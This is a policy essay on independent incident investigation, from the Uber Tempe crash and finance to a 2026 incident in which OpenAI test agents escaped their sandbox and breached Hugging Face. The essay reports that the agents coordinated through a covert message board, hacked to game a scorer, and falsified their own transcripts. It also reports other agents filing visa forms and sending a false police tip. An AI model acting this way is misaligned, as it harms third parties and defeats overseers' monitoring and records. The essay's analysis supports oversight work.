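The board listed the operator's failure to watch the road first in its statement of probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the footage. The board also cited Arizona's light oversight of the tests and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

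The criminal case was much narrower. In March 2019, eight months before the board finished, a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

The two outcomes are compatible, since a prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed a crime, and bad management often isn't one. But anyone who followed only the prosecution would have learned that the driver wasn't looking, but not about the one-second delay. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in Vasquez's position, who absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system. Without the board, the criminal case might have become the main public account of the crash.

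### A board for finance

The economist Andrew Lo proposed a "Capital Markets Safety Board" to Congress in November 2008. He developed the idea with Eric Fielding and Jian Helen Yang in a 2011 paper, *The National Transportation Safety Board: A Model for Systemic Risk Management*. They were impressed that the NTSB had done so much for safety with about 400 employees and no power to regulate. They attributed this largely to its focus on investigation and to the party system, which gave it access to many more experts than it could afford to employ.

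In 2008, a permanent board could have sent people to Lehman's offices on the weekend of the bankruptcy, months before the commission existed. It could have told the Fed to preserve its analysis of Lehman's collateral, or at least found out within days that no such analysis existed.

Publishing a weak bank's records during a panic could destroy the bank, a risk that doesn't arise when investigators publish evidence about a plane crash. Banks would also be less willing than airlines to open their records to rivals' experts, who would see their trading positions. A financial board would therefore probably have to keep its docket closed for longer, which would weaken one of the best features of the NTSB model.

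Congress instead used the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to create an Office of Financial Research, which can subpoena data from financial firms. Its main job is to study risks, and it makes no findings of probable cause. It is also part of the Treasury, which made many of the 2008 decisions that an investigator would want to examine. For transport, Congress had decided in 1974 that an investigator should not be part of a department whose decisions it might need to examine.

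### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Computer security's version of the NTSB, the Cyber Safety Review Board, lacked most of the features that make the NTSB work. President Biden created the board by executive order in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security ran it. Its members were government officials and people from private companies, all of whom had other jobs. It had no subpoena power. The department asked Congress for a law granting that power, but Congress did not pass one.

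The executive order told the board to start with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers had broken into several federal agencies. The board began instead with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, and never fully reviewed the SolarWinds attack. An independent body with a legal duty to investigate could not so easily have skipped a case that embarrassed the government.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's best work was a 2024 report on Chinese hackers who had used a digital key to forge access to Microsoft accounts and read senior American officials' email. The report called the intrusion preventable and blamed Microsoft's security culture. In September 2023, Microsoft had published a theory about how the hackers got the key. Microsoft told the board that November that the theory was inaccurate, but did not correct its public statement until March 2024, after the board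 had asked about it repeatedly. The board relied on voluntary cooperation, which Microsoft could have withdrawn at any time. It still could not establish how the hackers had obtained the key.

On 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The dismissals stopped the board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. By late 2025, the department had not appointed new members to the board.

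The NTSB lost two members in less than a year and kept working, because Congress had established it by law and its staff did not depend on any one member. A memo was enough to end the cyber board. Protecting a similar body from such disruption is probably more important than giving it subpoena power, though it needs both.

### Does the model suit rare failures?

The NTSB gets a lot of practice. It has investigated more than 154,000 aviation accidents since 1967, and in 2025 alone it issued 1,436 reports, only 18 of which needed a vote of its members. Its staff know what a normal flight recording looks like. Companies expect to deal with the same investigators again, so they have a reason to behave well. If a recommendation is wrong, later accidents may show it.

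An agency that investigates financial crises might wait decades for a case. By then its staff would have left or forgotten what they knew, and the people running its first big investigation would never have done one before. Firms that expected to deal with the agency only once would have less to lose by stalling, as Goldman Sachs did with the commission.

Smaller events could provide some of the missing practice. The best evidence about the Washington collision came from the thousands of near misses that preceded it. Between crises, a financial board could investigate flash crashes and small bank failures. This would keep its staff competent, but it would help less with causes that appear only on a large scale. A 2006 survey of small bank failures would have found very few, and would not have shown the effects of a nationwide fall in house prices.

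The lack of wreckage is probably a smaller problem. Software can leave better evidence than metal does, and investigators in Tempe knew what the car had computed at each moment, to within a fraction of a second. Unlike wreckage, though, this evidence lasts only if someone keeps the logs and the exact version of the software, and a company may delete or overwrite them in the ordinary course of business.

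A failure that spreads across many firms would be harder to replay than the Tempe crash. Uber could rerun its software against one recorded scene because nothing the car did in those seconds changed how Herzberg moved. If one firm's trading program had behaved differently during the flash crash, other firms' programs would have responded to the change. To test that properly, investigators would need working copies of all the important systems and the power to take them from competing companies.

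## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the computer systems of another company, Hugging Face. The harm was small and did not spread from firm to firm, so this was not a systemic failure, but it matters as an early test of how people explain a serious AI incident. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside researchers all published accounts within about six weeks, and these disagreed.

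### What happened

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was measuring how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools over many steps with little human direction) has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. It ran each agent on an isolated virtual computer without internet access, but the agents could install software from a package store inside OpenAI that they all shared.

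In its technical report, OpenAI traced the incident back to May, when it was training models on other tasks. On 8 May it accidentally gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files the agent could not reach. Four days later another agent, which was missing a different file, left a note in the package store asking for it. Other agents found the notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. By 26 May agents had used the store to reach the internet, and a month later they had administrator control of the store. On 4 July they overloaded it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

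The next day agents set up a new message board. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online. Hugging Face is a website where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent noted in its reasoning that it had a key that could delete or restart Hugging Face's servers, but it did neither.

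Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to agents that had taken control of part of its own research network. It found that they had used Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, because somebody had used them in the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, worked out from a conference talk by OpenAI staff that OpenAI learned from this reply that its own models were responsible.

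### How the explanation changed

Hugging Face, the victim, reported the incident first. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it blamed "an autonomous AI agent system" and said it did not know which model was behind it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility and said its models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. Hugging Face then published a detailed timeline, and Schneier (2026) quoted it at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

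Two more reports came out on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one and summarised it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Three outsiders whom OpenAI had allowed to study the agents' behaviour wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

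| Account | Who broke in | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 16 July | An "agent system" running an unknown model | Not stated |
| OpenAI, 21 July | Several OpenAI models | To get test solutions |
| Hugging Face's timeline, quoted by Schneier | One agent | To steal test solutions |
| Wijk and colleagues, 26 August | About 700 agents | Mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked |
| OpenAI, 26 August | A "collective", mostly running one research model | To look up solutions and to satisfy the scorer |

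The reported number of agents changed because the investigators had different records. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from its own logs and from logs it recovered from an outside machine that the agents had taken over. It could not see the message board inside OpenAI, where about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents had joined the attack. Hundreds of agents that share tools and passwords can look like one agent from the outside. The difference matters for prevention because a lone agent's escape would reveal only a weak barrier to the internet, while cooperation among 700 agents shows that the barriers between agents also failed.

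The agents' motive changed. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, so they did not need to steal any. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents devoted most of their joint work to getting around this check and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about it.

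The original explanation was still partly right. The three researchers had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records were the main reason for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications closely. The order of events is better evidence because it does not depend on interpreting the agents' motives. The agents broke into Hugging Face more than a day after learning to produce the flags.

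The agents gained nothing by this, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the second check. Any agent could have submitted its flag and passed. If the agents had known this, most of them would presumably have cheated quietly and stopped, and Hugging Face might never have been attacked. Their instructions apparently made the misunderstanding worse, because they included a warning that an agent would fail if it used any other approach. Forlini pointed out that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt. OpenAI should publish it, because a warning about a check that did not exist may have been one of the causes of the incident.

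In August, OpenAI still called looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, but it also described agents that kept attacking Hugging Face long after they had the right flag, which suggested a second motive. This second motive emerged five weeks after the first, sooner than any comparable revision in explanations of the financial crisis. Even so, most people had probably stopped paying attention to the incident by then.

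### Four suggested causes

The tasks are the best-documented cause. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This fits the idea that unsolvable tasks drove the behaviour, since an agent that could solve its task had little reason to look for help. But such tasks cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so if it spread the tasks evenly, thousands of agents must have had one of the 198, and only about 1,200 used the board.

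Training may also have contributed to the incident. OpenAI trains models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. A model can learn to earn the reward by cheating. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools during the run, and that the training had reinforced this behaviour. Secret communication between agents also increased, and OpenAI believes this grew out of exercises that deliberately taught models to work in teams. The research model had also trained while the first message board was available, so it may have practised using one.

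About 95% of the agents in the attack ran this research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The research model's training may explain its larger share, but OpenAI may also have launched more agents with that model or let them run for longer. The outside researchers' report does not include the figures needed to check.

The isolation was also weak. OpenAI has emphasised that the agents reached the internet by combining previously unknown flaws in the package store, but they did not need those flaws to find one another. In May they wrote their notes with the ordinary shared login that OpenAI had given them, and in July they needed only the permissions for installing software. OpenAI had put thousands of supposedly separate agents on a shared system that was not designed to keep its users apart.

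Finally, people missed or dismissed the warnings. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent use the message board and get onto the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff who responded traced the activity to an ExploitGym test that was using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI disclosed this in its technical report, but the 16-item timeline in its public summary leaves it out. The company says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand that the board existed or why it mattered.

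OpenAI has tested some of these causes by changing one factor at a time. It measured how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This evidence is valuable, but the summary does not identify the model, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiment.

OpenAI also reported that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The system reads a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before acting, and OpenAI had not been running it on these tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI had tuned the monitors it used in the investigation to catch this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, this incident was too easy a test of it. An alarm also helps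 only if somebody acts on it, and the 27 June alarm reached a person but the test continued.

Each of the four causes probably passes the counterfactual test, so accepting one does not rule out the others. But the blame differs from cause to cause. An impossible task can be an honest mistake by the test's writers, and an unknown flaw is partly bad luck, but OpenAI's staff decided to let the test run after 27 June. Schneier, a security expert, asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the American law against computer hacking. Apart from the legal question, how much blame OpenAI deserves depends largely on what its employees knew by the end of June, which the outside researchers had agreed not to investigate.

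### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI was under some pressure to involve outsiders. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The next day Hugging Face's chief executive asked for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. On 29 July OpenAI reached its agreement with METR and Redwood. It may have planned this anyway, since it was already working with the security company CrowdStrike.

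The agreement allowed three people to work at OpenAI's offices for two days and answer seven questions. The first six were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the incident. That question is reasonable, but it is also the one most likely to put some of the responsibility on the outside researchers who wrote ExploitGym.

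The agreement excluded the safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. It also did not include three topics from METR's ideas, published a day earlier, on what such an investigation should cover: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

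OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. It said that agents first got administrator control of the package store on 26 June and made their last serious attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. Those dates are sensible for a study of the break-in, but the message boards dated from May, and the agents went on attacking OpenAI's own network until 19 July. Even within the period, Wijk and colleagues saw almost nothing from before 7 July. They received one transcript from June and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical had happened in between.

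The researchers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked the company for records. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions, and soon added about 200 more. It had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers also questioned nine OpenAI researchers about the agents' behaviour and how the company had put the records together.

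The three researchers then checked how much they were missing, which was probably the best thing they did. They took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Of 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face, they could trace only three to an agent in their set. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It invited the researchers back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. They had now seen about 1,300 transcripts, and they could trace 99 messages in a new random sample of 100.

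The extra visits brought the investigators' time at OpenAI to six days and changed the findings. The investigators did not discover until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. A report written after the planned two days would have missed this, and its readers could not have known. Any investigator who receives a selection of records can run the same check without special powers, by sampling records from a separate source and seeing how many appear in the selection.

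OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. It used this right to cut details of how it had trained and used the research model, and to limit direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the researchers' private version. In return, the researchers could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any important cuts that were not disclosed in the text, and they stated that it had not. This statement helps readers judge whether to worry about the gaps without revealing what was removed, but they must still trust the researchers' judgement of what was important.

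METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but it did accept free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. METR estimated that this access was worth about $400,000. It was more a working expense than a reward, since the researchers could not have got through the material without it.

They had no access to the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a prudent way to handle a model that had just broken into another company, but it ruled out a replay like the ones Volvo and Uber ran after the Tempe crash. Nobody outside OpenAI could find out what the research model would have done if its instructions had included a way to report an impossible task.

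### Two new problems with the evidence

The agents at OpenAI spent days trying to tamper with their own transcripts, so investigators cannot trust those transcripts the way they would trust a plane's flight recorder. The agents expected the scorer to read the transcripts, so they looked for ways to make it appear that they had obtained the flag honestly. Some made the record show one command while they ran another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or over 7%, contained falsified entries. In one trial, an agent appeared to run a command that should have displayed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST".

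All the falsified entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments like this one. They doubted that they had missed anything more ambitious, since they would have expected to see some half-successful attempts too. But their automated search had missed at least one known case, and a good forgery would be hard to find. The copy of the message board may also contain undetected changes, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to alter the board. The researchers thought such tampering was unlikely but could not rule it out.

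The agents do not seem to have falsified their reasoning, and they apparently assumed that the scorer would not read it. In this incident, an agent's private reasoning may therefore be more reliable than the log of its actions, which is the reverse of what one would expect from a human suspect. However, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what drives its behaviour. One agent wrote of the attack, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This fits two of the suggested causes, but it is the agent's own account of its behaviour rather than a measurement of what caused it.

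The best protection against forged records is a second set kept by someone else. Hugging Face had its own logs and matched the agents' logs against them. The two radio recordings in the Washington collision served much the same purpose. The researchers had only OpenAI's records of what the agents did inside OpenAI.

The other problem was that the researchers gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had run about 5% of the agents in the attack. They did this because many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, far more than three people could read. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with serious mistakes. It overlooked a large amount of data for one chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

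The AI analyst also tended to favor the agents. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious or deceptive. When the researchers asked for a second review, another copy of the model suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had given their approval.

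Wijk and colleagues caught no deliberate lie, but said they were not confident that they would have noticed one. Still, the AI analysts helped to uncover the falsified entries, and there would have been no investigation on this scale without them. The opinion column *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) therefore goes too far in taking the incident as a sign that people cannot count on AI to keep other AI in check. But the risk of relying on a participant in the incident to help investigate it was partly avoidable. Hugging Face had analysed its own logs with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, after commercial models refused to handle the attack code. If OpenAI had agreed, the researchers could have rerun some of their searches on its computers with a similar model and compared the results.

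### Was the investigation independent?

Critics said that the investigation was not independent and that OpenAI got credit as if it were. They objected that OpenAI had decided what the three researchers could ask, which records they got and what they could publish, and that METR and Redwood depend on OpenAI's goodwill for access to the next incident. Most critics did not accuse the researchers of bad work.

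METR's history with OpenAI supports part of this. In an earlier review of OpenAI's safety tests, METR (2025) disclosed that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to send its post to OpenAI for approval. An organisation that regularly does this kind of work needs to stay on good terms with the few companies that make the most advanced models.

The researchers admitted that some of their decisions about drafting and redaction were affected by the concern that a harsh experience might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in. They stood by their conclusions, and praised OpenAI for answering questions openly and supplying more data than it had first agreed to. OpenAI simply describes the investigation as independent, and said it made its cuts to protect its intellectual property.

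The researchers seem to have reached their own conclusions. They contradicted OpenAI's public explanation of the motive and told the company that its first selection of transcripts was inadequate. An investigator under OpenAI's influence would probably have done neither. The critics' objection still applies to the questions the researchers had no chance to ask. The report is good evidence about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's managers behaved responsibly, and OpenAI should not cite it as if it did. The public has only the company's own account of how its managers behaved, and OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

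The two reports published on 26 August also confirm each other less than they appear to. OpenAI drew on the researchers' work for its own report, and the researchers did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

The British report on RBS is a useful comparison because the regulator was also investigating its own failure. But Parliament appointed the two reviewers and they reported to Parliament, so the regulator could not limit them to the topics it preferred. No public body backed the three researchers at OpenAI. If the company had refused their request for more transcripts, they could only have said so in their report, parts of which OpenAI could have edited.

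## What AI incident laws require, and proposals for independent investigators

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI chose its own investigators and limited what they could ask, and no law prevented this. Most AI incident laws only require a company to report certain events to a government office, not to preserve evidence or let outsiders investigate. A company could file a few-line report on time, delete the logs the next day and turn away every investigator without violating California's incident law.

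### Who must report, and how quickly

That law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer of such a model has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event count:

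- Somebody gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. Roughly, one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property, after a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escapes control.
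- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use nearly the same definition but give developers 72 hours to report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three laws effectively set a national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in all three states. Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office.

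| Law | In force | Who gets the report | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | A state office | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million |
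| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | AI Office | "Without undue delay" | 3% of yearly sales |

All three states also require a warning to the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The state laws would be little help in a financial crash. California does not count a fall in the value of shares as damage to property, and neither does New York, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. If AI trading agents wiped a trillion dollars off the stock market, none of that loss would count towards the $1 billion threshold. The agents also might not have done any of the listed things, since bad trading does not in itself involve a crime or an escape. The model's developer has the duty to report, but may know much less about the crash than the bank or fund using the model.

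### Why California never got a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

This was a natural reading at the time. Nobody was hurt and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion, so only the rule about deception could have applied. The law excludes tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. That exclusion does not cover OpenAI's test, which was designed to make models hack, although KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of test.

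Snow was also speaking 16 days before the outside researchers reported that agents had falsified records of their own actions. Falsifying records looks much more like deceiving the developer, although the state would still have to decide whether it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. In California, the company has to apply the definition before anyone has investigated.

The state would not have learned much from a report anyway. The law requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. OpenAI learned around 19 July that its own models were responsible, so its report would have been due in early August, about three weeks before it revised its account of the agents' motives. A developer may amend a report when it learns more but doesn't have to. The public would not have seen the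 report, because the law exempts such reports from public-records requests. From 2027 the office will send legislators a yearly summary with the companies' names removed.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. Wiener was running for Congress at the time, and nobody can test the claim. But SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, which might have put an independent auditor inside OpenAI before the summer.

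In August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It had opposed the law before the breach, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

California's attorney general has announced his own investigation. He enforces the law, so he will presumably look for violations. The British regulator's first inquiry into RBS also looked for violations, and it could not explain why the bank failed.

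### The European inquiries

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta thought the Act's definition arguably did not cover the breach, which caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no violation of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches but is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, concluded that OpenAI's breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

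The Act also exempts research. Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations during testing, and both OpenAI and Anthropic could say that their incidents happened during research. Officials may answer that a company that lets its agents escape has failed to assess its risks properly. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that legal experts questioned in October whether the Act extends that far.

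The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient, and in October the Commission sent both companies requests for more information on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. Fischer and Presta described this as opening an investigation, but a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. This had not changed by 6 December 2026. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open that month or in January.

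The Commission could at least ask follow-up questions without first deciding whether the breach was reportable. SB 53 does not give California's Office of Emergency Services a similar power.

### Late disclosures

Fischer and Presta describe two other incidents that came to light slowly. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company took a month to tell the Australian government, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

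*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes several cases that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October.

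The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but most of it came before Anthropic knew anything was wrong. California's 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so Anthropic could have met such a deadline easily. A law could shorten that kind of delay only if it also required monitoring. In the Medicare case, by contrast, OpenAI knew about the incident and waited to report it. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation. A rule could address this by asking for a quick provisional report and requiring corrections later.

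### What the White House added

In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House's AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing the disclosure process. But Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that didn't report one.

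In mid-October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a set of voluntary practices that is probably the most useful federal contribution. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take and compromises the controls its operator had set. Hoefer notes that this counts even if nobody outside the company is affected, and that it does not cover agents acting mainly on an attacker's instructions. The agencies define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

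The Hugging Face breach clearly qualifies under this definition, and the visa applications very likely do, though neither qualified under the state laws. The agencies also ask companies to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did and analyse the root cause. This guidance is much better than the state laws, but following it is voluntary.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

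GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) proposes making much of this law. It would require companies to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. In the July case, one agent at OpenAI had a key that could have deleted Hugging Face's servers, which is a near miss in the ordinary sense. The model behind most of the attack was never on sale, so a law that covered only released products would probably not have covered the attack. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) has that weakness because its regime would apply only after deployment.

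GovAI also wants a more reliable way to tell whose agent did something, which would have helped Hugging Face in July. Other recommendations are to specify what data developers must preserve and to test "safe harbor" arrangements, which give a company some legal protection if it reports early and candidly. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, someone would check that they had done it, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry. This is more leverage than the NTSB has, since nobody has to follow its recommendations.

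GovAI's most ambitious recommendation is to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. If companies decide which ones are serious enough, this would repeat the main weakness of SB 53. A public body could decide instead, but it would need reports of smaller incidents too, so that it could choose which to investigate.

### What evidence to keep

The only records SB 53 requires developers to keep are the unredacted versions of documents they published with redactions, which they must keep for five years. The Illinois law adds the auditor's report to this requirement. Neither law mentions incident logs.

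A useful preservation rule would start from the ways an agent can go wrong, because each requires different evidence. To check whether the developer built or trained the agent badly, investigators need training records and a working copy of the model. To check whether something misled the agent while it was working, such as a malicious web page or a message from another agent, they need a full log of its instructions, messages and tools, including the permissions each tool gave it. The best evidence of whether the agent simply misunderstood its task is usually its chain of thought.

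These records are easily lost. In the July incident, OpenAI erased the agents' first message board when it rebuilt its package store, and SB 53 would not have required it to make a copy. Agents could also tamper with the records. METR argued in October that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most sensitive security systems, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Requiring companies to keep logs would not be enough if an agent could edit them, so companies should copy the logs, as events happen, to a system that the agents cannot reach.

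### What investigators need

METR set out what outside researchers would need for a full investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. They should be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or get access to the environments in which the agents worked
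- interview staff
- search the training data with automated classifiers, for example to count how often similar incidents happened during training.

In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI granted only the interviews and most of the relevant transcripts.

METR suggested going further with ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour goes away. This tests a counterfactual on the system itself, whereas economists studying 2008 could only rerun a simplified model of the economy. But retraining a large model would be very expensive, so researchers might have to use a smaller one that behaves differently.

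METR also wanted investigators to ask whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably remove the causes. METR has some stake in the idea because it would be a natural choice to do this work, but the list seems reasonable. The proposal's weakness is that it relies on companies to agree, so a company with something to hide can refuse.

Illinois comes closest to giving outsiders a right to inspect AI developers' materials. From January 2028, its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

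The company still picks the auditor, who checks whether the company followed the rules and doesn't have to explain why an incident happened. But those rules include the company's own published procedures for responding to critical incidents. An auditor could therefore ask why staff let a test continue after an alarm, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June, if the procedures covered that kind of alarm.

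Another question is who should employ the investigators. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compared incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and an agency without regulatory powers as an important design decision. Congressman Ro Khanna has called for an AI Safety Institute that would regulate reinforcement learning, the kind of training he blames for the July incident. If the institute also investigated incidents, it would sometimes have to decide whether its own rules had failed. Congress made the NTSB independent to avoid this conflict of interest.

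### Objections

Companies object that investigators would see their trade secrets. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on the premises and prohibit them from copying documents or taking notes. These restrictions are tolerable for checking a policy manual but would make it very hard to investigate an incident with more than a thousand long transcripts. A binding confidentiality agreement, with penalties for leaks, would protect the company about as well and hinder the investigation less.

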